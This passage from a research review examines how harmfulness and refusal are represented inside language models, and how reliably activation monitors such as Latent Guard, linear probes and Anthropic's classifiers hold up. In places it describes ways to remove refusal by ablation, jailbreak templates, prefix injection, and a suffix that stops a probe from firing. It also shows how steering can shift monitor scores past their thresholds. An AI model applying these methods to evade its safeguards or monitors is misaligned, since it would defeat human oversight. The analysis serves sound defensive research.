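The dependence seems loose, however, because harmfulness does not always lead to refusal. Chua and colleagues tried to strengthen the link by fine-tuning models so that the readings for both directions rise on harmful requests. Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen2.5-7B. But the training also taught the models to write explicit refusals, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from linking the two directions.

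### Does it matter where researchers add the vectors?

In the reply-inversion task, Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness vector only to the tokens before the harm question. They added the refusal vector to every input token, including the closing markers just before the answer. The refusal vector could therefore make "No" more likely directly where the model produced its answer, whereas the harmfulness vector could affect the answer only through the model's representation of the request.

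The opposite answers might also come from where the researchers added the vectors, rather than from a difference between the vectors. The same vector might signal danger when added to the request and prompt a refusal when added just before the reply.

The researchers made this choice because adding the refusal vector only to the instruction tokens in Qwen2 had almost no effect on the answer. That result is arguably better evidence than the main comparison, because both vectors are added to the instruction tokens and only the harmfulness vector changes the answer. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the refusal vector comes from the end of the prompt and may not work as well elsewhere.

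In a further experiment, the researchers extracted a harmful-minus-harmless vector at each of several tokens, from just before the end of the instruction to the end of the prompt. They added each vector to the same tokens, those before the harm question. In both Qwen2 and Llama 3, the vector from the last instruction token was the most effective at changing the answer from "No" to "Certainly". So the vectors have different effects even when added in the same place, though some of the difference could come from their lengths.

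The wording of the harm question is a smaller concern. Some models ignored the question and answered the original request, so Zhao and colleagues adapted the wording to each model. This was reasonable, but it gave them some freedom to choose wordings that produced the expected contrast. They also compared the two vectors with each other but not with random vectors, which would have shown how many answers change when an arbitrary vector is added. They call the paper an "existence proof" and accept that models may encode harm and refusal in other ways, some of them interleaved.

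### The 2026 repeat

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the harmfulness half of the task on newer models. Adding the harm direction flipped 33% of replies on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 23% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The Llama result did not hold in a stricter test that matched the lengths of the added vectors and used a random direction as a control. In that test, adding the harm direction flipped no replies and, if anything, pushed them slightly towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on Qwen alone.

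Steering strength evidently matters a great deal. An earlier attempt with an unscaled difference-in-means vector found no effect, which Reblitz-Richardson attributes to the vector's size. The 33% result on Qwen would be more convincing with a random control like the one that undermined the Llama result.

The failure on Llama 3.1 suggests that the effect may not be general, especially since Llama 3 was the model on which the harmfulness direction caused the most refusals. It doesn't directly contradict the success on Llama 3, because the model version and experimental details differ. The repeat also did not test the refusal direction, so the evidence that the two directions have different effects still comes from the original study.

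*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) uses a design that would address several of these gaps. It steers with vectors for individual categories of harm, scores the model's attribution of harm and its refusals separately, and includes five random controls. Its main results were consistent across two separate samples of 100 harmless prompts. Using the same procedure on the general harmfulness and refusal directions, with equal lengths and the same tokens, would be a much better test than the existing ones.

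### What happens to judgment without refusal?

If refusal depends on harmfulness but not the reverse, removing refusal should leave a model's judgment of harm intact. Zhao and colleagues trained models not to refuse by fine-tuning them on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed.

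However, the refusal signal survived this training too, so the experiment doesn't cleanly test what happens without it. At the last prompt token, the researchers computed a vector from harmless requests to the harmful ones that the fine-tuned model now answered. Adding this vector to harmless requests still caused many refusals.

Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction by editing one layer's weights so that the layer could no longer add anything along that direction. Each model judged the same 48 moral scenarios before and after the edit.

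| Model | Harmful requests refused, before → after | Judgment accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% → 0% | 0.75 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% → 0% | 0.875 → 0.812 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% → 47.5% | 0.75 → 0.604 |

In OLMo and Qwen, refusals disappeared and judgment changed no more than it did when random directions were removed instead. In a separate test of OLMo with different requests, refusals also fell from 25% to zero, while judgment accuracy barely differed (0.73 against 0.75).

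In Llama, by contrast, removing the refusal direction lowered accuracy by 0.146, or 7 of the 48 scenarios, with a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.25. Removing random directions of the same size left accuracy at about 0.747, and removing a direction for the assistant's persona left it at 0.75. The drop therefore seems specific to the refusal direction, though the sample is small.

At half strength, the edit had already lowered Llama's judgment accuracy by 0.083, while the model still refused 90% of harmful requests. The drop in accuracy therefore wasn't caused by the model ceasing to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson argues that Llama's refusal draws on a broad range of moral content, so its refusal direction contains some of that content.

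A bias towards one answer could also lower accuracy. In the reply-inversion task, subtracting the refusal direction pushed Qwen2 towards "Certainly" even when that was wrong. The random controls don't rule out a similar bias in Llama, because random directions have no particular connection to accepting or declining.

Judging moral scenarios is also a different task from recognising a harmful request, so a model could lose some accuracy at the first without losing any at the second. The Llama 3.1 result therefore does not directly contradict the reply-inversion results, in which subtracting the refusal direction did not stop the model from calling harmful requests harmful.

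### Removing each direction in turn

Reblitz-Richardson also tested the refusal and moral-judgment directions in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the pair whose angle we looked at earlier. The experiment ablated one direction at a time from the output of layer 16, at every token, and each time measured both refusals on 100 harmful requests and accuracy on 120 moral questions.

| Direction ablated | Refusal rate | Judgment accuracy | Newly refused | Newly answered |
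|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0.742 | – | – |
| Judgment | 74% | 0.758 | 12 | 0 |
| Refusal | 78% | 0.750 | 33 | 17 |
| Persona | 63% | 0.725 | 1 | 0 |
| Random (five directions) | 62% each | 0.733 to 0.750 | 0 | 0 |

Oddly, ablating the refusal direction made the model refuse more often overall. It changed the outcome for half of the requests, turning some refusals into answers and some answers into refusals. The 17 new answers all began with "Certainly, however" and redirected the user. Ablating activations at one layer is evidently a different intervention from editing the weights, which had eliminated refusals in the same model.

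Despite this disruption to refusal, judgment accuracy stayed within the range seen with random directions, although the test could have missed a change of up to about 0.13. But ablating the judgment direction raised the refusal rate by 12 percentage points (95% interval 6 to 19). Influence seems to run only from judgment to refusal, much as it seems to run from harmfulness to refusal in Zhao and colleagues' work.

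This influence may mean that the model uses its moral judgment when deciding whether to refuse, or that the ablation disturbed something else close to the refusal mechanism. Reblitz-Richardson proposes checking whether the model had nearly refused the 12 newly refused requests before the ablation, but has not yet done so.

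## How much of what a model represents about harm does refusal use?

In OLMo-3-7B, the decision to refuse seems to use a signal for harm and little of the model's other moral content. The main evidence is a patching experiment in a single-author preprint by Reblitz-Richardson from September 2026. The experiment is small, and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B seems to use a much wider range of moral content.

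### Patching part of one request into another

The experiment used pairs of requests with similar wording and opposite intentions, like the embezzlement pair described earlier. Reblitz-Richardson ran one request, replaced some of its activations with those of its partner, and measured how far the internal readings along the refusal and judgment directions moved at the control token just before the reply. These outcomes don't measure changes in what the model wrote.

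Let $h$ be the activation of the request being run and $h^{*}$ that of its partner. A patch restricted to $k$ perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of $P$, gives

$$h' = h + PP^{\top}(h^{*} - h)$$

The patch carries over only the part of the difference that lies in the chosen subspace. In the two-entry example from the start, the bomb request had the activation (6, 4) and the cake request had (3, 1). A full patch would change the bomb request's activation to (3, 1), while a patch restricted to the first entry would change it to (3, 4). *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the restricted patch is the same as the full one if the subspace contains the whole difference between the two activations.

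The subspace in this experiment represents moral content. Reblitz-Richardson compared matched moral and neutral texts, such as a shopper who returns extra change and a shopper who merely counts it, and found the directions that account for most of the differences. The transfer coefficient for the top $k$ of these directions is

$$R(k) = \frac{\text{change in the reading from the restricted patch}}{\text{change in the reading from the full patch}}$$

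In a preliminary test on 23 pairs, the full patch changed the refusal reading by −0.083 and a patch restricted to a three-dimensional moral subspace changed it by −0.028, giving a coefficient of 0.34. The coefficient for judgment was 0.52. Patching a random three-dimensional subspace had almost no effect on refusal.

### Refusal levels off while judgment keeps rising

The main experiment pooled 42 pairs and widened the moral subspace from 1 direction to 16.

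| Directions patched | Judgment transfer | Refusal transfer | 95% interval for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.41 |

Going from 3 directions to 16 raised judgment transfer by 0.20 but did not raise refusal transfer. The extra directions evidently carry content that the model can use in its judgments, but refusal doesn't seem to depend on that content.

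Patching a single harm direction gave a refusal transfer of 0.33, at least as much as patching all 16 moral directions together. So harm and refusal are connected, but only narrowly, since adding more moral content to the patch doesn't increase the transfer.

The first row shows the risk of choosing directions by variance. The top moral direction accounts for the most variance and has a cosine of 0.35 with the harm direction, but patching it changed neither reading much.

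### What else does refusal depend on?

The transfer coefficient measures how much of refusal's response comes through the subspace, not how much of the subspace refusal uses. A low value does not mean that refusal has few inputs. About 76% of refusal's response came from outside the 16 moral directions.

The harm direction accounts for only some of that. In the first 23 pairs, patching the harm direction changed the refusal reading by −0.026. Patching the three-dimensional moral subspace with the harm direction removed changed it by −0.013, which is near the limit of what the experiment could detect. These two parts are perpendicular, so if their effects add, they come to −0.039, or 47% of the full effect. Adding them is plausible because the separate effects of patching the moral subspace and patching everything outside it summed to 110% of the full effect. More than half of the effect on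 refusal in OLMo would then come from outside both the harm direction and the moral subspace.

The remainder could include the topic and wording of the request. Removing a set of features made Gemma-2-9B refuse fewer harmful requests, and Khindkar and Povarova classified the 15 top-ranked features in that set. Only three were directly about harm. Four were about subjects that harmful requests often involve, such as biology procedures and security credentials, and four about the form of the discourse.

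The character, or persona, that a model adopts may be another input to refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports that the cosine between a persona direction and the refusal direction is −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, compared with less than 0.05 in magnitude for random directions. These cosines suggest that the two directions are related, but they can't show that persona is an input to refusal.

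### How secure is the contrast with judgment?

The 42 pairs are the original 23 plus 19 from a replication, for which Reblitz-Richardson wrote 48 new pairs and kept the 19 that passed the same screening test. On the new pairs alone, refusal transfer was 0.05, 0.22, 0.16 and 0.20, so the plateau appeared again, but its interval reached zero. The replication tested only the refusal curve, because all the analyses use the same set of pairs for the judgment figures.

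More seriously, the experiment does not establish a difference between refusal and judgment. Reblitz-Richardson tested one version of this contrast by comparing how much of the full effect the restricted patch reproduced for each outcome. The difference was 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Based on a power calculation, 42 pairs were expected to be too few, and about 140 would probably be enough.

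Reblitz-Richardson relies instead on the interval for refusal at 16 directions, 0.13 to 0.41, which is well below judgment's 0.66. This is reasonable support, but the comparison treats 0.66 as exact. A formula in which refusal transfer equals judgment transfer up to a ceiling of 0.25 also fits the four points closely. That fit adds little evidence, because three of the points are on the plateau and any flat line at the right height would fit those three.

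The gap also depends on the layer. The results above are from layer 16 of OLMo's 32. At layer 12, refusal transfer was 0.43 and judgment transfer was 0.53, a gap of 0.10 compared with 0.42 at layer 16. The claim that refusal uses only a small part of the moral content therefore has much less support at layer 12.

No other group appears to have repeated the experiment, and Reblitz-Richardson's companion paper on methods describes replication outside the research programme as future work. The nearest independent evidence is indirect and comes from *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026). It found that harm can still be read from a model's activations when a request arrives through software tools instead of conversation, although the harm directions differ somewhat and refusal changes. This fits the idea that refusal uses only part of the available harm information,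 but it doesn't show how large that part is.

### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

The other models do not all follow OLMo's pattern.

| Model | Refusal transfer | Judgment transfer | Harm direction alone | When refusal settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 | At layer 16 or later |
| OLMo-3-7B, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.53 | – | As above |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 | Before layer 16 |
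| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.38 | Still responsive at layer 14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | – | – | – | Can change during reasoning |

In Llama, the moral subspace reproduced most of the effect on both refusal and judgment, and much more of the effect on refusal than the harm direction did. The moral directions driving Llama's refusals do not seem to be just several kinds of harm. Reblitz-Richardson built a four-dimensional harm subspace, which captured 21% of those directions, while a four-dimensional subspace for positive and negative sentiment captured 24%. However, this check used directions that matter when harmful content is added, whereas the transfer figure of 0.85 comes from removing it.

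This breadth is the basis for Reblitz-Richardson's explanation, given earlier, of why removing Llama's refusal direction also harmed its moral judgment.

Qwen's refusals use more than the single harm direction, but it is unclear whether they use moral content as broadly as its judgments do or somewhat less. The gap between refusal and judgment is 0.12, and with 19 pairs its interval runs from −0.04 to 0.25.

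For GPT-OSS, the only evidence is cosine similarity. In the model's written reasoning, the refusal direction has a cosine of 0.13 with the part of the moral subspace perpendicular to harm, well below its cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction, given earlier. Nobody has done the patching experiment on this model, so it is unclear whether its decision to refuse depends on the harm direction.

### Patching too late

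Refusal can also appear independent of harm because the researcher intervened after the decision. In the earlier example, a layer turns $(x, y)$ into $(x + y, y)$, where $x$ is refusal and $y$ is harm. Lowering $y$ before this layer lowers refusal, but lowering it afterwards doesn't, because the layer has already added $y$ to $x$. Someone who patched only after the layer would conclude that harm and refusal are independent, even though harm had determined the decision.

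Something like this seems to happen in Llama. When Reblitz-Richardson patched in the content of the less harmful request, the refusal reading changed by −0.12 at layer 8, −0.11 at layer 12 and −0.20 at layer 14, but by only −0.014 at layer 16, with an interval that included zero. An earlier set of patches at layer 16 moved Llama's judgment readings consistently and its refusal readings erratically, so the patching method was working.

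The transfer coefficient also becomes unreliable at that point, because its denominator is the full effect on refusal. When Reblitz-Richardson tried to compare refusal with judgment in Llama using saturated refusal readings, the interval ran from −2.3 to 4.9, which is too wide to be useful. The comparison of Llama with OLMo therefore uses layer 12, which is within the range where removing harm still had a clear effect in Llama. Reblitz-Richardson chose the exact layer within that range.

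Measuring too late can also create differences between models. Let $a$ be the size of the effect of adding harmful content and $r$ the size of the effect of removing it. Reblitz-Richardson measured the asymmetry as

$$A = \frac{a - r}{a + r}$$

The difference in $A$ between Llama and OLMo depended on the layer. At layer 16 in Llama, $a$ was 0.142 and $r$ was 0.014, so $A$ was 0.82, while OLMo's $A$ was −0.20. This difference of 1.03 made it look as though Llama had a special mechanism that locks refusals in place. At layer 12, $A$ was −0.28 in Llama and −0.54 in OLMo, a difference of 0.26.

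An early decision doesn't fully explain Llama's behaviour at layer 16. Removing harmful content there had little effect, but adding it still raised the refusal reading, which shouldn't have happened if the decision were already settled. Perhaps a late layer can still turn an answer into a refusal but not a refusal into an answer.

The layer at which a model settles on refusal may depend on how the model was trained to refuse. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained chat models from the Llama-3.1-8B base model and patched each layer in turn. In two of the three versions, the effect on refusal was lowest at layer 12 and then rose gradually. They interpret the layers from 16 onward as carrying out the refusal. These results don't strictly conflict with Reblitz-Richardson's, because the two studies used different patches and measurements, but they are a reason not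 to assume that Llama 3.1 models in general settle on refusal early.

### Where the refusal direction comes from

Refusal may use only part of a model's moral content because the two develop at different stages. The moral content comes from pretraining, while most of the refusal mechanism seems to come from post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into a chat model.

Reblitz-Richardson tracked the moral subspace in OLMo-3 through training. After 1,000 steps, the subspace already had a cosine of 0.869 with its final pretraining form, and this reached 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning on example replies then rotated the subspace, lowering the cosine to 0.757, and the later stages of post-training barely moved it. By contrast, the chat model's refusal direction has only a weak precursor in the base model, with the cosine of 0.155 given earlier.

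Independent studies support a post-training origin:

- Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied OLMo-2 with 1 billion parameters. The base model rarely refused, and ablating its harmful-minus-harmless direction had almost no effect. After fine-tuning on example replies, the model refused nearly all the harmful test requests and had a direction whose removal reduced refusals. Later training left this direction largely unchanged but made ablating it more effective.
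- *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found very low cosines between the refusal directions of base models and those of their chat versions. Base-model directions also generally failed to steer the chat models. The reverse can work, however. Earlier research cited in the paper found that chat-model directions can steer base models, some of which already refuse a few harmful requests.
- Nguyen and colleagues found that training moved the refusal direction away from the base model's in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, by different routes for different training methods.

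None of these studies measured what refusal uses as input, but they suggest that the post-training method could affect how much of the model's existing moral content refusal uses.

A related experiment shows that post-training can affect how closely a model's behaviour follows its moral judgment. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked models which action was right for a person under pressure, then separately put the models in that person's place. Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B sometimes chose the action it had judged wrong. Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from the same base weights, showed no detectable gap between judgment and choice. The experiment tested choices of action rather than refusals, and the refusal result comes from the same author, so this isn't an independent test of that result.

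### Does a narrower input make refusal easier to reverse?

Reblitz-Richardson proposes that the less a refusal decision uses of what the model represents about harm, the easier the decision is to reverse. The most direct evidence of reversal comes from GPT-OSS. When Reblitz-Richardson began the model's reasoning with an argument that a harmless request was dangerous, the model refused in all 7 cases. When the reasoning began with a strong argument that a harmful request was legitimate, the model complied in 6 of 10 cases, and in 5 of 10 when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test.

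Refusal in OLMo and GPT-OSS seems to depend mostly on harm, and it settles late or can still be changed by argument. Refusal in Llama depends on more than harm and settles early. This fits the proposal, but three models are too few to test it. If refusal depends on more than harm in one of three models and settles early in one, these will be the same model a third of the time by chance. The models also differ in developer, size, tokenizer and whether they reason before answering, any of which might explain the pattern. Qwen adds no evidence because what its refusal depends on is unresolved. Reblitz-Richardson accepts these limits and presents the link between what refusal depends on and when it settles as a hypothesis.

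The preprint also suggests that ablating a single direction can remove refusal because refusal has a narrow input. This claim is weaker, because ablating the refusal direction acts on the output of the decision, and a single output direction would be equally easy to remove however many inputs the model used to compute it. Two of the four models also fit this explanation poorly. Qwen's refusals draw on more than the harm direction, yet editing out its refusal direction eliminated them. GPT-OSS's refusals seem to depend on harm, but ablating its end-of-prompt refusal direction turned only 4% of them into coherent answers.

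Patching and ablation can also give different results for the same signal. According to *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), a patch's effect depends on how much the signal differs between the two requests, whereas ablation's effect depends on the signal's level in the request being run. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of its signals is positive. On a harmful request, one signal contributes 1 and the others contribute 2. On the matched harmless request, the first signal is −4. Patching in that value lowers the sum from 3 to −2, so the model answers. Ablating the signal sets it to 0, which lowers the sum only to 2, so the model still refuses.

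Refusal may instead be harder to remove when it occupies more dimensions. Labunets trained OLMo-2 to refuse 40 harmless chemistry prompts, varying the number of different tokens that opened the refusals from 1 to 16. More varied openings spread the refusal activations over more dimensions, and ablating the difference in means then removed fewer refusals. The prompts were the same each time, so this effect came from the variety of the replies alone.

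A proper test of the proposed link would start from one base model and vary only the post-training. Nguyen and colleagues have already built most of what this requires. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: on example replies, on replies with written reasoning about safety, and on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The training settings and most of the data were the same, although the third method used 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000.

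Running the rank sweep on these nine models, at several layers and with about 140 pairs per model, would show whether refusal draws on more moral content under some training methods than others. The researchers would also need to measure how easily argument reverses each model's refusals, using requests that the model initially refuses about half the time so that its refusal rate can rise or fall. They would need to measure the dimensions of refusal itself as well, since Labunets found that these affect ablation. If the proposal is right, models whose refusals draw on more moral content should be harder to argue out of refusing than other models from the same base.

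## Does a harm monitor stay reliable while the model is steered?

Steering can disrupt a harm monitor even when the steering and monitoring directions are nearly perpendicular. The angle between them gives the exact change in the monitor's score, but only at the layer where the steering happens. Monitors that take their measurements before the steering starts avoid this problem. The safeguards that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described also avoid it, because they use monitors to escalate or block requests rather than to steer the model.

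### How far steering moves the score

Suppose a linear monitor scores an activation by its dot product with a unit vector $w$, and someone adds a unit steering vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$ at the same layer. The score then shifts by $\alpha$ times the cosine between $w$ and $v$. In the study of invented names, Galeone and colleagues steered with a strength of 15 and measured a cosine of 0.12 between their token detector and refusal vector. These values would shift the score by 15 × 0.12, or 1.8. A harmless request that scored 2 below the threshold would then be only 0.2 below it.

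If harmless requests scored 2 below the threshold on average, with a standard deviation of 1 and a normal distribution, the shift would raise the false-alarm rate from 2.3% to 42%. Steering the other way would push harmful requests below the threshold. With a cosine of 0.016, which is typical of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the shift would be 0.24 and the false-alarm rate would rise only to 3.9%. How small the cosine needs to be therefore depends on the steering strength and on how widely the scores vary.

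This kind of shift is easy to correct because it is the same for every request. It doesn't change the ranking of requests or the AUC, and raising the threshold by 1.8 restores every original decision. Removing the component of $v$ along $w$ also works, since it makes the shift zero. Ablation is harder to correct for because it changes each score by an amount that depends on the activation, so it can change the ranking.

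The corrections are exact only at the steered layer, because later layers can turn a perpendicular push into one that changes the monitor's score. In the earlier example of a layer that turns $(x, y)$ into $(x + y, y)$, a push of 15 along $(0, 1)$ doesn't change the score if the monitor reads the first entry before the layer, but raises it by 15 if the monitor reads the first entry after the layer.

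Steering cannot change activations at earlier layers, or at tokens before the first steered token, whatever the angle between the monitor and steering directions. A monitor that reads the last token of a request therefore gives the same score whether or not someone steers the reply. In a conversation, this guarantee covers only the first request, because tokens in later requests can attend to steered tokens in earlier replies.

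### Latent Guard

Monitors often combine readings from many layers, which makes the effect of steering harder to calculate. One such monitor is Latent Guard, which Zhao and colleagues built on their harmfulness representation. It computes the score $\Delta_{\text{harmful}}$, defined earlier, using averages for 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and classifies a request as harmful if the score is positive.

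If $\hat u_H$ and $\hat u_S$ are unit vectors along the harmful and harmless averages, the score at one layer is

$$s(h) = \frac{h^{\top}(\hat u_H - \hat u_S)}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

The monitor's score at each layer is a dot product divided by the length of the activation, and steering changes both. If someone steers a 32-layer model at layer 12, including at the instruction tokens, the scores at the first 11 layers stay the same and the score at layer 12 is easy to calculate. The scores at the other 20 layers depend on how those layers process the change, so one has to measure them.

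Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta fine-tuned to classify requests as safe or unsafe. They tested both on harmful requests that the chat models had answered and harmless requests that the chat models had refused. The table gives the percentage of requests that each guard classified correctly, with Latent Guard first.

| Requests | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
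|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with adversarial suffix | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
| Harmful, reworded persuasively | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Harmful, in a jailbreak template | 100.0 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmful, answered without a jailbreak | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Harmless, refused | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

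Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons and tied in one. It did worse on adversarial suffixes in Llama 3, and on plainly worded harmful requests and jailbreak templates (53.5% against 91.4%) in Qwen2. Its biggest advantage was on persuasively reworded requests, although it still missed more than half of them in Llama 2.

Four of the five rows contain only harmful requests, so a guard that flags too much will score well on them. This may have helped the Llama 2 version, which passed only 35.3% of safe prompts on ToxicChat, although it classified every refused harmless request correctly here.

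Latent Guard's readings changed little after fine-tuning that weakened refusal, which is encouraging, but fine-tuning and steering change activations in different ways. The comparison with Llama Guard also used unsteered models. In the reply-inversion task, adding the refusal direction mostly left Qwen2's answers about harm unchanged, so a harmfulness monitor might stay reliable under this kind of steering. But the monitor's score could cross its threshold even if the model's answers stayed the same.

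### Does the monitor read harm or something that goes with it?

A monitor may respond to something that usually accompanies harm, such as hostile wording or a suspicious format. This can work well until steering or a new kind of prompt changes one without the other.

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) trained probes on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound dangerous, then put harmless requests into a jailbreak template. The probes flagged 78% of these in Falcon-Mamba-7B and all of them in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They were evidently responding to the template. After the researchers added harmless requests in templates to the training data, false alarms in these three models fell to zero, and the probes still caught the harmful requests.

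Retraining didn't always work. In Zamba2-7B, which combines attention with another way of carrying information between tokens, a retrained probe at one of the two places tested still flagged every harmless request in a template. Probes can also make the opposite error. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that humour could lower a probe's score on high-stakes prompts, and that ethical-sounding language misled it, as in prompts advocating "responsible money laundering".

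A monitor that accurately identifies a dangerous situation may still be poor at predicting what the model will do in it. Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of unsafe replies they had begun for the model. The probes identified the prompt's subject area with an AUC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behaviour had an AUC of 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. For five of six pairs of subject areas, probes trained in one failed to beat that baseline in the other.

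The two AUCs alone are not a fair comparison. The subject is already in the prompt, but the model's next action may be partly random, so even a perfect probe might not predict it with an AUC of 1. The probes' failure to transfer between subjects is better evidence that they had mostly learned about the situation.

In a second test, whose result is harder to dismiss, Fomin and colleagues found a direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned Qwen coding model from its original version (AUC 1.000). But the reading along this direction never crossed the alarm threshold in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe reply.

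A probe that identifies the subject of a request could give the same score before and after someone steers the model into complying. That is fine if the monitor is meant to block dangerous requests, but it would not detect that the model had become more willing to help with them.

### A necessity check

Researchers usually check that a monitor's direction detects a property and that adding it changes the model's behaviour. But adding enough of a direction may change behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use it. Someone on an online forum therefore proposed ablating the direction as well, and treating it as a cause of the behaviour only if the behaviour then changes in the expected way.

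The check first computes two versions of the direction, the ordinary difference in means and a corrected version that removes the main axis of variation within each class. It uses the ordinary version if the cosine between the two is at least 0.80, and the corrected version otherwise. It then ablates the chosen vector at every token and computes a confidence interval for the change in behaviour. The check raises an alarm if the interval includes zero or the behaviour changes the wrong way.

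The poster reports tests of this on refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in models from four families. Of 22 cases, 17 passed and five raised alarms. The correction had a large effect in Gemma 2, where ablating the ordinary difference-in-means direction raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, while ablating the corrected direction lowered it by 17.

The poster's cutoff of 0.80 was chosen using the same 22 cases used to test the check, so the results don't show how well it would work on new models. The check can also wrongly flag a direction that the model uses, because later layers may restore the missing signal or another mechanism may take over.

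A monitor can be useful without passing this check, because a direction can track harm even if ablating it doesn't change the model's behaviour. Passing also doesn't show that a monitor is reliable. The standard refusal direction would pass in many models, since ablating it stops refusals. But many jailbreaks lower the reading along that direction, so a monitor based on it could miss the harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. The check is more useful for deciding whether to steer with a direction than whether to trust it as a monitor.

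### One direction to decide, another to act

Some proposed safeguards use one direction to decide when to intervene and another to change the output. Bosco and Srinivasan built such a safeguard for Falcon-Mamba-7B, which carries information between tokens with a running state instead of attention. A linear probe scores the prompt once, and if the score is above a threshold, the system adds a refusal direction throughout the reply. The refusal direction is a difference in means, computed separately from the probe's weights.

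The decision comes before the steering, so the steering cannot interfere with it. A probe that checked every token would be less stable. Bosco and Srinivasan note that tokens generated after a flagged prompt also score as harmful, so such a probe would keep triggering and push every reply towards refusal.

The steering direction blocks most attacks, while the probe reduces refusals of harmless requests. Under prefix injection, an attack that gets the model to open its reply agreeably, the full system cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 98% to 5%. Adding the refusal direction to every prompt, without using the probe, worked equally well against the attack. But the model then refused 86% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 12% when steering depended on the probe.

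It is less clear whether the system needs two directions. Bosco and Srinivasan state that adding the probe's own direction to activations doesn't control refusal. But the experiment they cite steered along other components of the refusal subspace, so it doesn't directly test the probe's direction.

A much simpler rule, which returns a fixed refusal whenever the same probe fires, worked just as well as steering. On a harder set of harmless requests, the steering system wrongly refused 46.3% and the simpler rule 47.5%, a difference too small to matter. Steering also worked only for short replies, and the results above are for 64 tokens. At 256 tokens, the researchers found no steering strength that both stopped the attack and kept the text coherent, whereas a fixed refusal has no such limit.

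An earlier method, conditional activation steering, also uses a detector to trigger steering. Bosco and Srinivasan tested their own version of it with the same probe, but took the steering direction from the residual stream instead of each block's output. A judge model counted every attack as a success, mostly because the replies had become repetitive nonsense. Weaker steering lowered the success rate to 41%, so the comparison depends heavily on steering strength.

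A system like this doesn't steer at all when its detector misses a harmful request. In RWKV-6, another model without attention, the probe flagged every plain harmful request but none of the same requests when a jailbreak gave the model a persona, so the system never steered on the jailbroken versions. Attackers can also target the detector directly. In Falcon-Mamba, a suffix designed to lower the average harm score across tokens stopped the probe from firing at all, and attack success rose from 6.7% to 95%. Giving more weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores fixed this, because harmless padding could no longer dilute the score.

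### Monitors in use at laboratories

AI labs have started to use activation monitors in their products. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was adding probes to monitor Claude's internal activity as it replies and flag potential misuse. The company said it could also block traffic it identified as malicious, and acknowledged that this would cause friction for legitimate security researchers.

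Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe an Anthropic system for detecting requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes. If the score is high enough, a separate language model examines the exchange too, and the final score is a weighted average:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

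In a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% overall. In about 1,700 hours of trying to break the system, testers found one serious vulnerability but no single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

This system doesn't steer the model, so steering can't interfere with the probe. If someone did steer the same model, any resulting shift in the probe's score would change which exchanges reach the second stage, and it would move the final score of those that do by 0.55 times the shift. A large enough downward shift would keep a harmful exchange from reaching the second stage.

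The effect of steering on the monitor's score would also be hard to predict. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes on Claude Sonnet 4 worked best when they combined activations from all layers. Steering shifts the score of such a probe by the sum of its effects at every layer from the steered one onwards, and the angle between the steering and probe directions gives only one term of that sum. The deployed probe also scores the reply as the model writes it, so it would read tokens that the steering had already affected.

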